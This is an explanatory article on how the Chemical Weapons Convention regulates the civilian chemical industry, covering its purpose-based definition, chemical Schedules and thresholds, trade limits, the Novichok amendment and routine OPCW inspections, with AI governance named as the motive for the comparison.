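# How the Chemical Weapons Convention accommodated the civilian chemical industry, and whether its design could work for AI

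## What the treaty bans and why it reaches into civilian factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that forbids its members to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a permanent body in The Hague, implements it. The treaty's 193 members, called States Parties, contain 98 per cent of the world's population, according to *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change* (2025), an article by Clapham and Hotchkiss, two of the OPCW's science staff.

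The Convention applies to private companies as well as armies. Firms that make or use certain chemicals report on them every year, and international inspectors visit some of their plants. These firms still sell products that a hostile government could turn into weapons. This combination of oversight and continued trade has led people who want international rules for artificial intelligence (AI), another technology with both civilian and military uses, to consider the Convention as a possible model.

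### Why a ban on use was not enough

Modern chemical warfare began on 22 April 1915, when German forces released about 160 tonnes of chlorine against Allied lines near Ypres, Belgium. The figure comes from *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a brief by the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS). Over the next three years the two sides used 17 toxic agents, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a background paper from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Horror at the results led governments to negotiate the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war.

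The Protocol covered only the use of chemical weapons. A government could research new agents, build factories for them and stockpile shells without breaking its word, and the major powers did so. Germany developed and stockpiled nerve agents before and during the Second World War. Both sides in that war held thousands of tonnes of chemical agents, though they did not use them against each other in combat. The United States, the Soviet Union and their allies kept adding to their stocks through the Cold War. A government that knows its rival has a stockpile has a reason to keep one too, whatever either has promised about using it.

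A ban on production removes that reason, but it is much harder to check than a ban on use, because a gas attack leaves victims and witnesses, while production happens indoors. Inspectors can use reconnaissance satellites to count missile silos, but not to identify what is inside a chemical reactor.

Inspectors cannot find chemical weapons production just by looking for weapons factories. Nuclear weapons need a large, specialised and costly industrial base, but almost any country can buy commercial equipment that could make chemical agents. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that nearly all of the chemicals that go into warfare agents also have legitimate uses in products such as pesticides, pharmaceuticals, plastics and paints, which is why they are called dual-use. If the production ban had covered only military arsenals, a government could have closed its arsenals and ordered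 the agents from a civilian firm. The same paper describes a serious possibility that a company might make agents for a foreign buyer without its own government knowing.

### A ban defined by purpose

A list of banned chemicals would not have solved the problem. Banning every chemical with a weapons use would have shut down much of the industry, but exempting those with civilian uses would have left most weapons ingredients legal. The list would also have gone out of date when somebody invented a new agent.

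The negotiators instead defined a chemical weapon by what its holder intends to do with it. Under Article II of the Convention, every toxic chemical and every precursor is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule is called the general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm humans or animals through its chemical action on life processes, regardless of its origin or method of production. A precursor is any reactant that takes part, at any stage, in producing a toxic chemical.

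Article II permits four kinds of purpose:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as the testing of gas masks;
- military purposes that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, which would cover a rocket fuel that happens to be poisonous;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

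Negotiators struggled with the last of these until the final weeks. Police forces around the world use tear gas, but delegations worried that armies might develop such irritants into new non-lethal weapons, making it impossible to tell a "real" chemical warfare unit from a "non-lethal" one. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), written by the chairman of the talks, records the compromise that police may use riot control agents at home but no State Party may use them as a method of warfare.

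The Convention lists the lawful purposes for toxic chemicals and bans them for any other purpose, so the ban covers even agents that nobody has yet invented. It also covers munitions and devices specifically designed to release toxic chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use with those munitions and devices. Each part counts by itself, so a purpose-built shell is a chemical weapon even when it is empty and its filling is in another building.

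The second half of the rule matters because an outsider can observe a chemical's type and quantity more easily than the intention behind it. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this half the "principle of consistency". A defence laboratory that tests gas masks needs a small amount of nerve agent. If it had tonnes, mask-testing would no longer explain the stock, and the stock would be a chemical weapon whatever the laboratory's director said.

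Article II makes a similar allowance for reactions that yield unwanted products. A plant does not become a chemical weapons production facility merely because a chemical of the most dangerous kind forms there as an unavoidable by-product of lawful work, provided that the chemical makes up no more than 3 per cent of the total product and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection.

### Chlorine

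Chlorine, the gas that German troops released at Ypres, is one of the most useful chemicals in the world. Waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water. *ICCA and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2016 speech by Dooley on behalf of the world's chemical trade associations, credits it with perhaps the largest advance in public health in history. Industry makes, trades and consumes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, according to *What is a chemical weapon?*, a 2018 article on the disarmament website The Trench. At that rate, the world produces the amount released at Ypres about every minute and a half.

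Chlorine can be a chemical weapon even though it appears on none of the Convention's Schedules. These are three lists of chemicals, graded by danger and by civilian use, that settle much of what companies must report and inspectors check. Under the annex that contains them, the Schedules do not define chemical weapons. The general purpose criterion defines them by what a chemical is intended for. A cylinder of chlorine at a waterworks is lawful because its purpose is peaceful, but it becomes a chemical weapon once somebody means to release the gas on people. Chlorine was used this way in Syria, and the chemical industry's own associations condemned the attacks.

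The Trench gives two reasons why the negotiators left chlorine off the lists. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, none of them believed that anyone would choose it as a weapon again, and the volume in trade would have been too large for any inspection system to handle. They were wrong about its use as a weapon, but the volume is still a problem and shows a limit of the quantity test. A large waterworks may need several tonnes of chlorine, so the amount on the site gives no warning of an attack, even though the criterion bans both the attack and holding the gas for that purpose. For chemicals like this, the Convention relies on national governments, which must take the "necessary measures" to keep all toxic chemicals, listed or not, in lawful use. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* cites chlorine as an example and suggests reporting requirements,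 codes of practice and export controls among the possible measures.

### From the Geneva talks to 193 members

Work on a treaty against production began in the early 1970s in Geneva, in the multilateral forum now called the Conference on Disarmament. About 40 countries took part directly. Progress was very slow, and negotiators had no formal mandate until 1983, according to the chairman's note of 1992. In April 1984, US Vice President George Bush presented an American draft treaty in Geneva. He told the delegates that no sensible government signs a treaty unless it can verify that it is "getting what it contracted for". Verifying a production ban meant seeing inside other countries' factories.

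Outside events then sped up the negotiations. Iraq's large-scale use of chemical weapons in its war with Iran in the 1980s gave governments a new reason to finish, and the waning of the Cold War made it possible for the countries with the largest stockpiles to agree. During the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam Hussein threatened to use chemical weapons against the American-led coalition. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, negotiators by then believed they had limited time before international interest faded. They completed the text in early September 1992, with chemical companies advising on the inspection rules, and governments began signing it in Paris the following January.

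The Convention was to take effect six months after the 65th country ratified it, and no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. The Office of Technology Assessment expected it to take effect in early 1995, but it did not do so until April 1997. States that possessed chemical weapons then had ten years to destroy them, with a possible extension of five, but destruction took longer. The United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, finished in July 2023. By then States Parties had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes they had declared, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a paper for a United Nations conference. That total does not include any undeclared weapons. In September 2025, four countries remained outside the Convention: Israel, which had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea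 and South Sudan, which had never signed.

### Governments, companies and the OPCW

The Convention binds governments, so a chemical company has no duties under it until its own country passes a law that creates them. Each State Party must therefore pass laws that prohibit people and firms on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do. The government is accountable to the other members for every plant within its borders, including foreign-owned plants.

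Each government must also set up or designate a National Authority, an office that links domestic industry with the OPCW in The Hague. It collects figures from companies, and the government sends them to the OPCW as a declaration, a report of relevant plants and quantities. The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, compile the declarations and send inspectors to some of the plants. In these routine inspections, they check that the declaration is complete and accurate. Nobody has accused the company of anything, and the OPCW describes the visits as cooperative events in which its inspectors do not act as investigators.

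According to the OPCW's guidance on national implementation, a National Authority may need only one or two people inside an existing ministry if the country has no chemical weapons and little industry to declare, while a country with a large chemical sector may need a separate agency. The quality of the information the OPCW receives depends on these offices, because they have to find the companies the treaty covers. The Office of Technology Assessment expected this to be difficult even in the United States, where many smaller firms did not know that the treaty would apply to them.

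Responsibility for violations is divided the same way. If a company or an individual makes a chemical weapon, national courts can try the case under the law that the Convention required. If a government makes one, the other member governments take up the matter through the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, which includes every member, and its smaller Executive Council.

### The scale of the industry

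Before the Chemical Weapons Convention, arms control had barely touched private business. Most earlier agreements limited the number of weapons that armed forces could deploy, and governments could carry them out on military bases. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty brought inspectors into civilian nuclear plants, but there were relatively few such plants, and the United States, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, did not have to admit inspectors (it volunteered some of its plants). Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet teams could inspect two contractor-run aerospace factories in the United States, one in Maryland and one in Utah.

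The chemical industry was far larger. In 1993 the United States alone had roughly 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants, with about a third of the world's production capacity, and every U.S. state had at least 25 of them. American chemical companies employed 846,400 people in 1991 and shipped products worth $292 billion. They were among the country's most successful exporters, with a trade surplus of about $16 billion in 1992, when American goods trade as a whole ran a deficit of $96 billion. Any rule that slowed these plants down or exposed their trade secrets would have had a real economic cost. The 1992 chairman's note lists non-interference with legitimate chemical business among the aims the inspection system had to balance.

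The industry has since grown and moved. Cefic's *2025 Facts and Figures* (2025), from the European chemical industry's trade association, puts European turnover at €635 billion, or 13 per cent of the world market, which implies global sales of nearly €5 trillion a year. China's share is 46 per cent. IISD's *ICCA Report Highlights Chemical Industry's Contribution to Global Economy* (2019), which summarises a study by the industry's international trade body, reports that the industry directly employed about 15 million people worldwide in 2017.

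The OPCW carried out 4,891 industry inspections between 1997 and August 2025, or just over 170 a year. Many chemical plants fall below the reporting thresholds and never enter the system, but at that pace inspectors would still need more than a century to visit as many plants as the United States had in 1993. The Convention could therefore work only if it specified which chemicals and factories inspectors should focus on.

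## How the treaty sorts chemicals: four examples

The Convention sorts chemicals into four groups, and a factory's reporting duties and its chance of inspection depend on which group its products belong to. Three of the groups are the Schedules, and the fourth is discrete organic chemicals that appear on no Schedule, which include most individually identifiable carbon compounds.

The treaty's annex on chemicals, printed in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, gives criteria for each of its three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons, or easily could be, and have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that pose a risk, in some cases because they have been used as weapons, but that industry may make in bulk. Each schedule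 lists toxic chemicals in part A and precursors in part B. Some entries name a single chemical, and others describe a whole family, occasionally with named exceptions.

UK government guidance for companies (2016) describes the lists as based roughly on commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare. In practice, chemicals with more civilian use get less scrutiny. The table gives the thresholds in the Verification Annex, which contains the treaty's inspection rules. All amounts are per calendar year.

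| Group | What counts | Declare above | Routine inspection possible above | Sale to countries outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (sarin) | Production | Any amount, except in laboratories making under 100 g for research or medicine | Every declared facility | Banned |
| Schedule 2A, chemicals marked with an asterisk | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg | Banned |
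| Schedule 2A, other chemicals | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Banned |
| Schedule 2B precursors (thiodiglycol) | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Banned |
| Schedule 3 (phosgene) | Production only | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Allowed with an end-use certificate |
| Unlisted discrete organic chemicals | Production only | 200 tonnes at the whole site | 200 tonnes | No special rule |
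| Unlisted discrete organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Production only | 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes | No special rule |

The thresholds determine who reports and who may be inspected, but not what is legal. Under the general purpose criterion, even one kilogram of phosgene is a chemical weapon if its owner intends to poison people with it.

### Sarin

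Sarin, a nerve agent with no ordinary commercial market, is a Schedule 1 chemical. A State Party may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It may hold no more than 1 tonne of them in total at any time, and may acquire no more than 1 tonne in total in a year.

The treaty also limits the equipment. A country that makes these chemicals must normally do so at a "single small-scale facility" that its government has approved. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and all the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The production lines may not be set up to run continuously. An inspector can check these limits by looking at the equipment, without relying on the facility's production records.

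The treaty makes a few exceptions for smaller quantities. One additional facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, and other facilities may each make up to 10 kg a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for those civilian purposes does not have to declare anything to the OPCW.

At least 180 days before one of the larger facilities opens, the government must send the OPCW its exact location, an inventory of equipment and detailed diagrams. Each year, the government must also forecast the coming year's production and report on the year before, including the amount of each chemical made, the precursors used, and the recipient and purpose of every shipment within the country. The OPCW may inspect all these facilities, whatever they produce, and monitor them with instruments. By March 2026, 24 States Parties had filed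 that year's plans for such facilities, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

A State Party may transfer sarin only to another State Party, and only for the same four purposes. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer, and the recipient may not pass the sarin on to a third country. In 1999, States Parties relaxed the notice period for one Schedule 1 chemical, saxitoxin. For medical or diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams, governments need only give notice by the time of transfer.

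Countries apply these limits through national licences. In Britain, 11 organisations received licences in 2025 to handle Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, and only two of them were allowed to produce any. These figures are from the *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) by the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which houses Britain's National Authority. One shipment of a Schedule 1 chemical entered the country that year.

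### Thiodiglycol

Thiodiglycol is a solvent used in inks and a precursor of mustard gas, which puts it in part B of Schedule 2. Companies may make and use any amount of it for peaceful purposes, but they have to account for it.

Users have to declare as well as manufacturers. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, which reproduces the treaty's rules, a site must declare if any of its plants produced, processed or consumed more than 1 tonne in any of the previous three calendar years, or expects to do so in the next. Blending a chemical into a product counts as processing, so an ink maker that mixes in 2 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year has to declare, and must keep declaring for a time after it stops.

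The declaration identifies the building, its production capacity, and whether the plant is dedicated to this work or can make other things too. It gives the total amount of the chemical that the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and the purpose of the work, including whether the chemical went to another manufacturer, to a trader or abroad. Governments must send these reports within 90 days after the year ends, and forecasts at least 60 days before the next year begins. If a company adds work to its plans later, the government must report it at least five days before the work starts.

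The declaration thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals are one-tenth of the inspection thresholds (UK government, 2025). A site that uses between 1 and 10 tonnes of thiodiglycol is declared to the OPCW but does not receive routine inspections. A site that uses more than 10 tonnes must receive a first inspection. How often inspectors return depends on the risk they find, including how toxic the products are, how much the site stores and how easily someone could convert the plant to make toxic chemicals.

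The rules are stricter for the toxic chemicals in part A. BZ, an incapacitating agent, is the only one marked with an asterisk. A plant must declare BZ above 1 kg and may receive inspectors above 10 kg.

Governments also report national totals for each Schedule 2 chemical, with imports and exports broken down by partner country. In Britain even the smallest quantities count towards the totals for Schedules 2 and 3. In 2025, 253 British organisations supplied figures for these totals, while only nine had Schedule 2 activities large enough for an individual declaration.

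One country's recorded exports to another should match the other's recorded imports, so the OPCW can check one against the other. The figures do not always match, partly because governments had not agreed on what "import" and "export" meant. According to the World Trade Organization, States Parties tried to fix this in 2008 by defining an import, for declarations, as the physical movement of a chemical into a country's territory.

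### Phosgene

Armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War. Industry now uses it in bulk to make plastics, and the treaty lists it in Schedule 3. The rules for phosgene, as described in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, require declarations only from sites that produce it. A plastics factory that buys phosgene and uses it up doesn't have to file a plant declaration, however much it buys.

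A site that makes 40 tonnes of phosgene a year, and nothing else that the treaty covers, is above the declaration threshold of 30 tonnes, so the company must report to its National Authority. The government then sends the OPCW a forecast before the year starts and a report after it ends. These give the site's name, owner and location, its main activities, and the purpose of the phosgene. Producers of Schedule 3 chemicals report the amount only as a range, which for this site is the lowest one, from 30 to 200 tonnes.

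The OPCW now knows where the plant is and roughly what it does, but it cannot select the plant for a routine inspection because only plants that produce more than 200 tonnes are eligible. Inspectors could still come if another State Party suspected a violation and requested a challenge inspection, which can cover any site, declared or not.

If production rose to 250 tonnes, the site would enter a pool from which the OPCW picks plants to inspect at random. The OPCW weights the selection to spread inspections fairly across the world and to reflect what it knows about each site. If production fell to 25 tonnes, the company would no longer have to declare the plant, and its output would appear only in the national total. Britain adds up the output of all the plants on a site before applying the threshold. The UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals*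 (2025) gives the example of three plants on one site that expect to make 10, 5 and 6 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical. The company has nothing to submit because the total is 21 tonnes, which is below the threshold.

Reporting output in ranges helps companies because a competitor could learn a good deal about a firm's costs and market share from the exact figure. Schedule 3 has five ranges, the highest of which is anything above 100,000 tonnes. Other governments can ask the OPCW for the list of declared sites and the chemicals made there, but they are not entitled to the quantities.

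Few countries have plants like these. By the end of March 2026, 37 States Parties had declared planned activities at Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 sites for that year. In Britain, 14 organisations declared Schedule 3 production in 1998 and none did in 2025.

### A plant that makes only unlisted chemicals

A factory that makes no chemicals on any Schedule may still have to declare because of what its equipment could make. The American *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* explain that this requirement is meant to identify plants capable of making chemical warfare agents or their precursors. A manufacturer that can switch between many complex carbon compounds might also be able to switch to a prohibited one.

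Discrete organic chemicals include every compound of carbon except carbon's oxides and sulfides and the metal carbonates. A site must declare if it made a combined total of more than 200 tonnes of unlisted discrete organic chemicals in the previous year. It must also declare if a single plant made more than 30 tonnes of one such chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements that occur in many of the chemicals on the Schedules.

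The treaty exempts sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons, which are compounds of carbon and hydrogen such as the main ingredients of petrol. Without this exemption, the OPCW would receive declarations from oil refineries worldwide. Governments also leave polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, out of their declarations, although the treaty does not explicitly exempt them.

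The remaining plants require little paperwork. Once a year the government lists each site's name, owner, location and main activities, the approximate number of relevant plants, and a production range. The company does not have to name its chemicals, identify its customers or forecast next year's output.

Any site that declares more than 200 tonnes of unlisted chemicals is open to inspection. A plant that declares between 30 and 200 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine is open to inspection only if its whole site exceeds 200 tonnes. The treaty delayed these inspections until the fourth year after it took effect, which gave the OPCW time to begin with the listed chemicals. The OPCW also uses weighted random selection to choose which plants that make unlisted chemicals to inspect.

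The treaty also limits how many inspections a country can receive each year at its Schedule 3 sites and unlisted plants combined. The maximum is three plus 5 per cent of the country's declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 declared sites can therefore receive up to eight inspections, and a country with 340 or more can receive up to 20. The limit keeps inspections from concentrating in the countries with the largest industries, but it also makes each plant in those countries less likely to be inspected.

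### Listed chemicals in mixtures

Many companies handle listed chemicals only as part of a mixture, such as a cleaning fluid or an ink. Requiring declarations for every trace would have covered many firms of little interest to inspectors. The treaty therefore generally exempts mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical, unless the chemical's total weight and ease of recovery pose a risk. The treaty left States Parties to decide what counted as low.

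The OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2 and 3* (2000) settled part of the question. Companies need not declare mixtures that contain 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 2 precursor or any Schedule 3 chemical. An ink maker need not declare a solvent that is 20 per cent thiodiglycol, but the exemption does not cover one that is 40 per cent thiodiglycol.

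States Parties found it harder to agree on a concentration limit for the toxic chemicals in part A of Schedule 2, because even a weak mixture can contain a dangerous quantity of them. They did not adopt the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A\* Chemicals* until 2009. The guidelines exempt mixtures that contain 1 per cent or less from declaration. Between 1 and 10 per cent, a company is exempt only if the annual amount is below the inspection threshold.

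Governments then had to write the limits into their own laws, and some were slow. The United States did not lower its limit for these chemicals until 2023, according to a US rule published by WTTL, a trade newsletter. In July 2025 the OPCW was still asking governments whether they had applied the 2009 decision (*Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4*, 2025). As long as national limits differ, a company in one country may have to declare a mixture that its competitor in another country need not declare.

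### Customers outside the treaty

The treaty favours trade between its members. They may not keep restrictions on peaceful chemical trade with one another that conflict with their obligations under the treaty. Companies in non-member countries face trade limits, which again depend on how much civilian use a chemical has.

Schedule 1 chemicals may not go to non-members. Since April 2000, three years after the treaty took effect, companies in member states have also been barred from selling Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members or buying them from non-members. A German company may sell thiodiglycol to an ink maker in Brazil but not to one in Egypt or Israel, which are not members, even if the buyer's purpose is entirely peaceful.

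Phosgene and the other Schedule 3 chemicals may still go to non-members, but the exporting government must first obtain a certificate from the receiving government. In it, the receiving government promises that the chemicals will be used only for permitted purposes and will not be transferred again. It also states the types and quantities of the chemicals, what they are for, and the name and address of each end-user. The treaty requires no certificate for unlisted organic chemicals, although the general ban on helping anyone to make chemical weapons still applies.

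These rules give a government a commercial reason to join, since its companies lose suppliers and customers if it does not. Extending the ban to Schedule 3 would have increased the pressure, because many more factories depend on bulk chemicals, but it would also have cost members' exporters more.

### Adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1

The Schedules need updating when governments learn of new agents, so the negotiators made them easier to change than the rest of the treaty. An ordinary amendment must pass at a special conference with no State Party voting against it, and every country that voted for it must then ratify it. To change a Schedule, a State Party sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who evaluates it, and the Executive Council then makes a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no State Party objects within 90 days, the change passes. If any State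 Party objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides.

The Schedules stayed the same for more than two decades. Their first change concerned Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but did not try to have them listed, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of weapon. Inspectors can use a published list to learn what to look for, but a hostile government can also use it to learn what might be worth making.

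This changed after attackers used a Novichok agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. In October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia submitted a rival package of five proposals in November. The Executive Council supported the joint proposal in January 2019 and rejected Russia's package in February, largely because the OPCW's staff concluded that one of the five proposals did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the joint proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's package, so both went to the Conference.

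Russia dropped the disputed part, and in November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, about 20 months after the original proposal (OPCW, 2020). It added the two Novichok families, one further Novichok agent, and the carbamates, an unrelated group of nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never developed into weapons.

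The governments disagreed about how broad the new entries should be. According to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), the two families in the joint proposal cover roughly 300 billion theoretically possible molecules, even on a restricted count. Critics, including Russia, objected that some of these might not be very toxic. Russia's versions of the two entries covered only a handful of chemicals. A narrow entry is easier to apply, but it leaves out chemicals closely related to a known agent.

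Using Novichoks as weapons was already illegal before 2020, because the general purpose criterion covers any toxic chemical. Listing them made them subject to the same rules as sarin, including the 1-tonne limit, declarations and inspections. A defence laboratory that makes them to test protective equipment must now report the work if it makes more than the exempt quantities. The new duties did not extend to facilities already dismantled. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the agents originated. If Russia finished the demolition before June 2020, it would not have to declare the site under the new entries.

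In August 2020, less than three months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that was on none of the Schedules. Kelle concludes that no list can be complete and recommends that States Parties reaffirm the general purpose criterion. The criterion makes an attack with an unlisted agent illegal, but it does not give inspectors advance notice. A laboratory does not have to declare a small amount of such an agent to the OPCW until States Parties add it to a Schedule.

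### What is lost by focusing on the least-used chemicals

British records show that inspection rates fall steeply from Schedule 1 to unlisted chemicals. From 1997 to 2025, Britain received about one inspection for every two yearly declarations by organisations under Schedule 1, about one for every seven under Schedule 2, one for every 26 under Schedule 3 and one for every 33 by makers of unlisted organic chemicals. The comparison is rough because some of these organisations were below the inspection thresholds and inspections of plants making unlisted chemicals started later.

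A site could make 190 tonnes of phosgene a year, more than the weight of chlorine that German forces released at Ypres, without becoming eligible for routine inspection under Schedule 3. The threshold reflects the scale of ordinary business more than the amount that would matter in an attack. Lowering it to 10 tonnes, the inspection threshold for thiodiglycol, would give inspectors more information, but it would also make many more ordinary plants eligible for inspection under a system that manages fewer than 200 industry inspections a year.

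The rules that ease reporting for companies also limit what the OPCW can learn from declarations. A phosgene producer that reports output of 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes could double its production and still report the same range, and its domestic customers do not declare how they use what they buy. The OPCW can therefore see where large-scale production happens, but it cannot trace each tonne to its final use. That job belongs to national governments, and some miss even basic deadlines. Of the 90 States Parties that declared relevant activities for 2024, 21 did so late.

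The least certain part of the system is its treatment of flexible factories. A plant may make harmless products with equipment that could make something much more dangerous, yet sites that make only unlisted chemicals provide the least information. The OPCW has partly compensated by choosing to inspect such sites. All three industrial sites it inspected in Britain in 2025 made unlisted organic chemicals, and at one, inspectors took and analysed samples to check that the plant's activities matched its declaration.

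## What happens when inspectors visit a chemical plant

A hypothetical English ink maker uses 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, which is enough to open its factory to routine inspection under Schedule 2. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK National Authority's guide for British firms, describes the inspection procedure from the first phone call to the final report. The escorts and airports below are British, but the limits on notice and time come from the treaty and apply in every State Party.

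### Selection and notice

The OPCW selects sites using an algorithm that takes into account the risk each site appears to pose, based on its declarations, and how long ago, if ever, inspectors last visited.

After selecting the ink factory, the OPCW must notify the British government at least 48 hours before its inspectors arrive there. The National Authority phones the company immediately, then confirms in writing who is coming, when they will arrive and what they will focus on. The managers should already know what to expect, because British officials make a preliminary visit to every newly declared Schedule 2 site.

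Two to four inspectors normally come, or up to six if they plan to take samples. They are full-time OPCW staff with technical training. They land at one of six designated airports, where their British escorts meet them. The escorts are usually two civil servants and a scientist from the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down. They open the inspection mandate, the team's written instructions from the OPCW's Director-General, and check the inspectors' passports and equipment against it. The government has 12 hours from the team's arrival in the country to get the inspectors to the factory.

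### Inside the factory

The visit begins with a company briefing, which may last up to three hours but usually takes about one. The inspectors arrive knowing little about how the factory works, because the ink maker's declaration gives quantities of thiodiglycol but does not describe the manufacturing process. A manager explains the layout of the site, how the company worked out its declared figures, and what other listed chemicals it keeps. The inspectors may then tour the site before proposing a plan for the rest of the visit.

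The mandate generally requires inspectors to check that the declared figures are accurate, that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals (and above all is not making any), and that nobody is diverting listed chemicals to prohibited purposes.

The team walks through the plant that uses thiodiglycol, as well as the control room, warehouses, laboratories and waste treatment area, looking for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. It may also ask to see disused plants and the first-aid room. The inspectors watch the equipment running but do not operate it. The British guide advises companies to have details ready about their air filters, vapour detectors, reactor materials and emergency medicines. Staff who worked with a nerve agent would need far more protection than staff who mix ink, so inspectors would question safety equipment that looks excessive for the declared work.

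The inspectors then turn to the company's records. They check whether the thiodiglycol that came in matches what was used, sold, thrown away or left over. This is called a mass balance:

opening stock + production + purchases = consumption + sales + waste and losses + closing stock

Suppose the ink maker started the year with 2 tonnes and bought 15. It mixed 14 tonnes into ink, sent half a tonne away as waste and had 2.5 tonnes left at the end of the year. Both sides of the equation come to 17 tonnes. If the warehouse had held only 1 tonne, the company would have to explain what happened to the missing 1.5 tonnes.

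At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors do this for the three previous calendar years and for the current year up to the day of the visit. They compare the totals with invoices, delivery notes, production logs and stock counts. This works well for chemicals the company bought and recorded, but it doesn't cover chemicals that never entered the records, so the inspectors also need to see the site.

Inspectors can also test samples, but they rarely do. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reports that inspectors completed six sampling missions in 2025, 3 per cent of that year's industry inspections. A factory employee takes the sample while the inspectors and escorts watch. The team analyses it on site if there is a suitable laboratory, or nearby if there is not. As a last resort, and if the National Authority agrees, the sample may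 go to an OPCW-approved laboratory. A government may not refuse the sampling or the inspection.

All this can take up to 96 hours. The treaty allows inspectors to work around the clock, but in practice they try to keep to the factory's normal hours.

### The report

The team has another 24 hours to write up its preliminary findings. The company and the escorts read the draft and may ask for changes if it contains mistakes or sensitive business information. The team leader and the National Authority then sign it, and the company receives a copy. Before the inspectors leave, the escorts check that the team has erased its computer drives and is not taking any documents without the company's consent.

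Back in The Hague, the team leader discusses the findings with senior staff. The OPCW usually sends its final report to the government within two weeks, and the government passes a copy to the company. Both may comment on it.

Inspectors often find minor discrepancies, such as an out-of-date company name, and the OPCW recommends correcting these in the next declaration. If a company has left out a plant or badly misstated a quantity, the report records an "issue requiring further attention", and the company and government must correct the declaration and send it again.

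The most serious finding is an "uncertainty", which means that the inspectors could not complete the mass balance because records were missing, or could not see enough of the site to rule out Schedule 1 production. An uncertainty suggests to other governments that the inspected country is breaking the treaty, though it does not prove that anyone has made a weapon. The UK National Authority describes uncertainties as very rare. In Britain, a company that caused one could face prosecution for keeping inadequate records or denying access.

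### Visits to other kinds of site

Inspectors give more notice and spend less time at sites that handle less dangerous chemicals. The table also includes challenge inspections, which follow an accusation. The last column shows the average number of days inspectors spent per visit to each type of site, based on the OPCW's annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

| Type of site | Minimum notice | Maximum inspection time | Average inspector-days per visit, 2024 |
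|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before arrival in the country | No limit | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 96 hours | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours | 10 |
| Unlisted discrete organic chemicals | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours | 8 |
| Any site, in a challenge inspection | 12 hours before arrival in the country | 84 hours | None took place |

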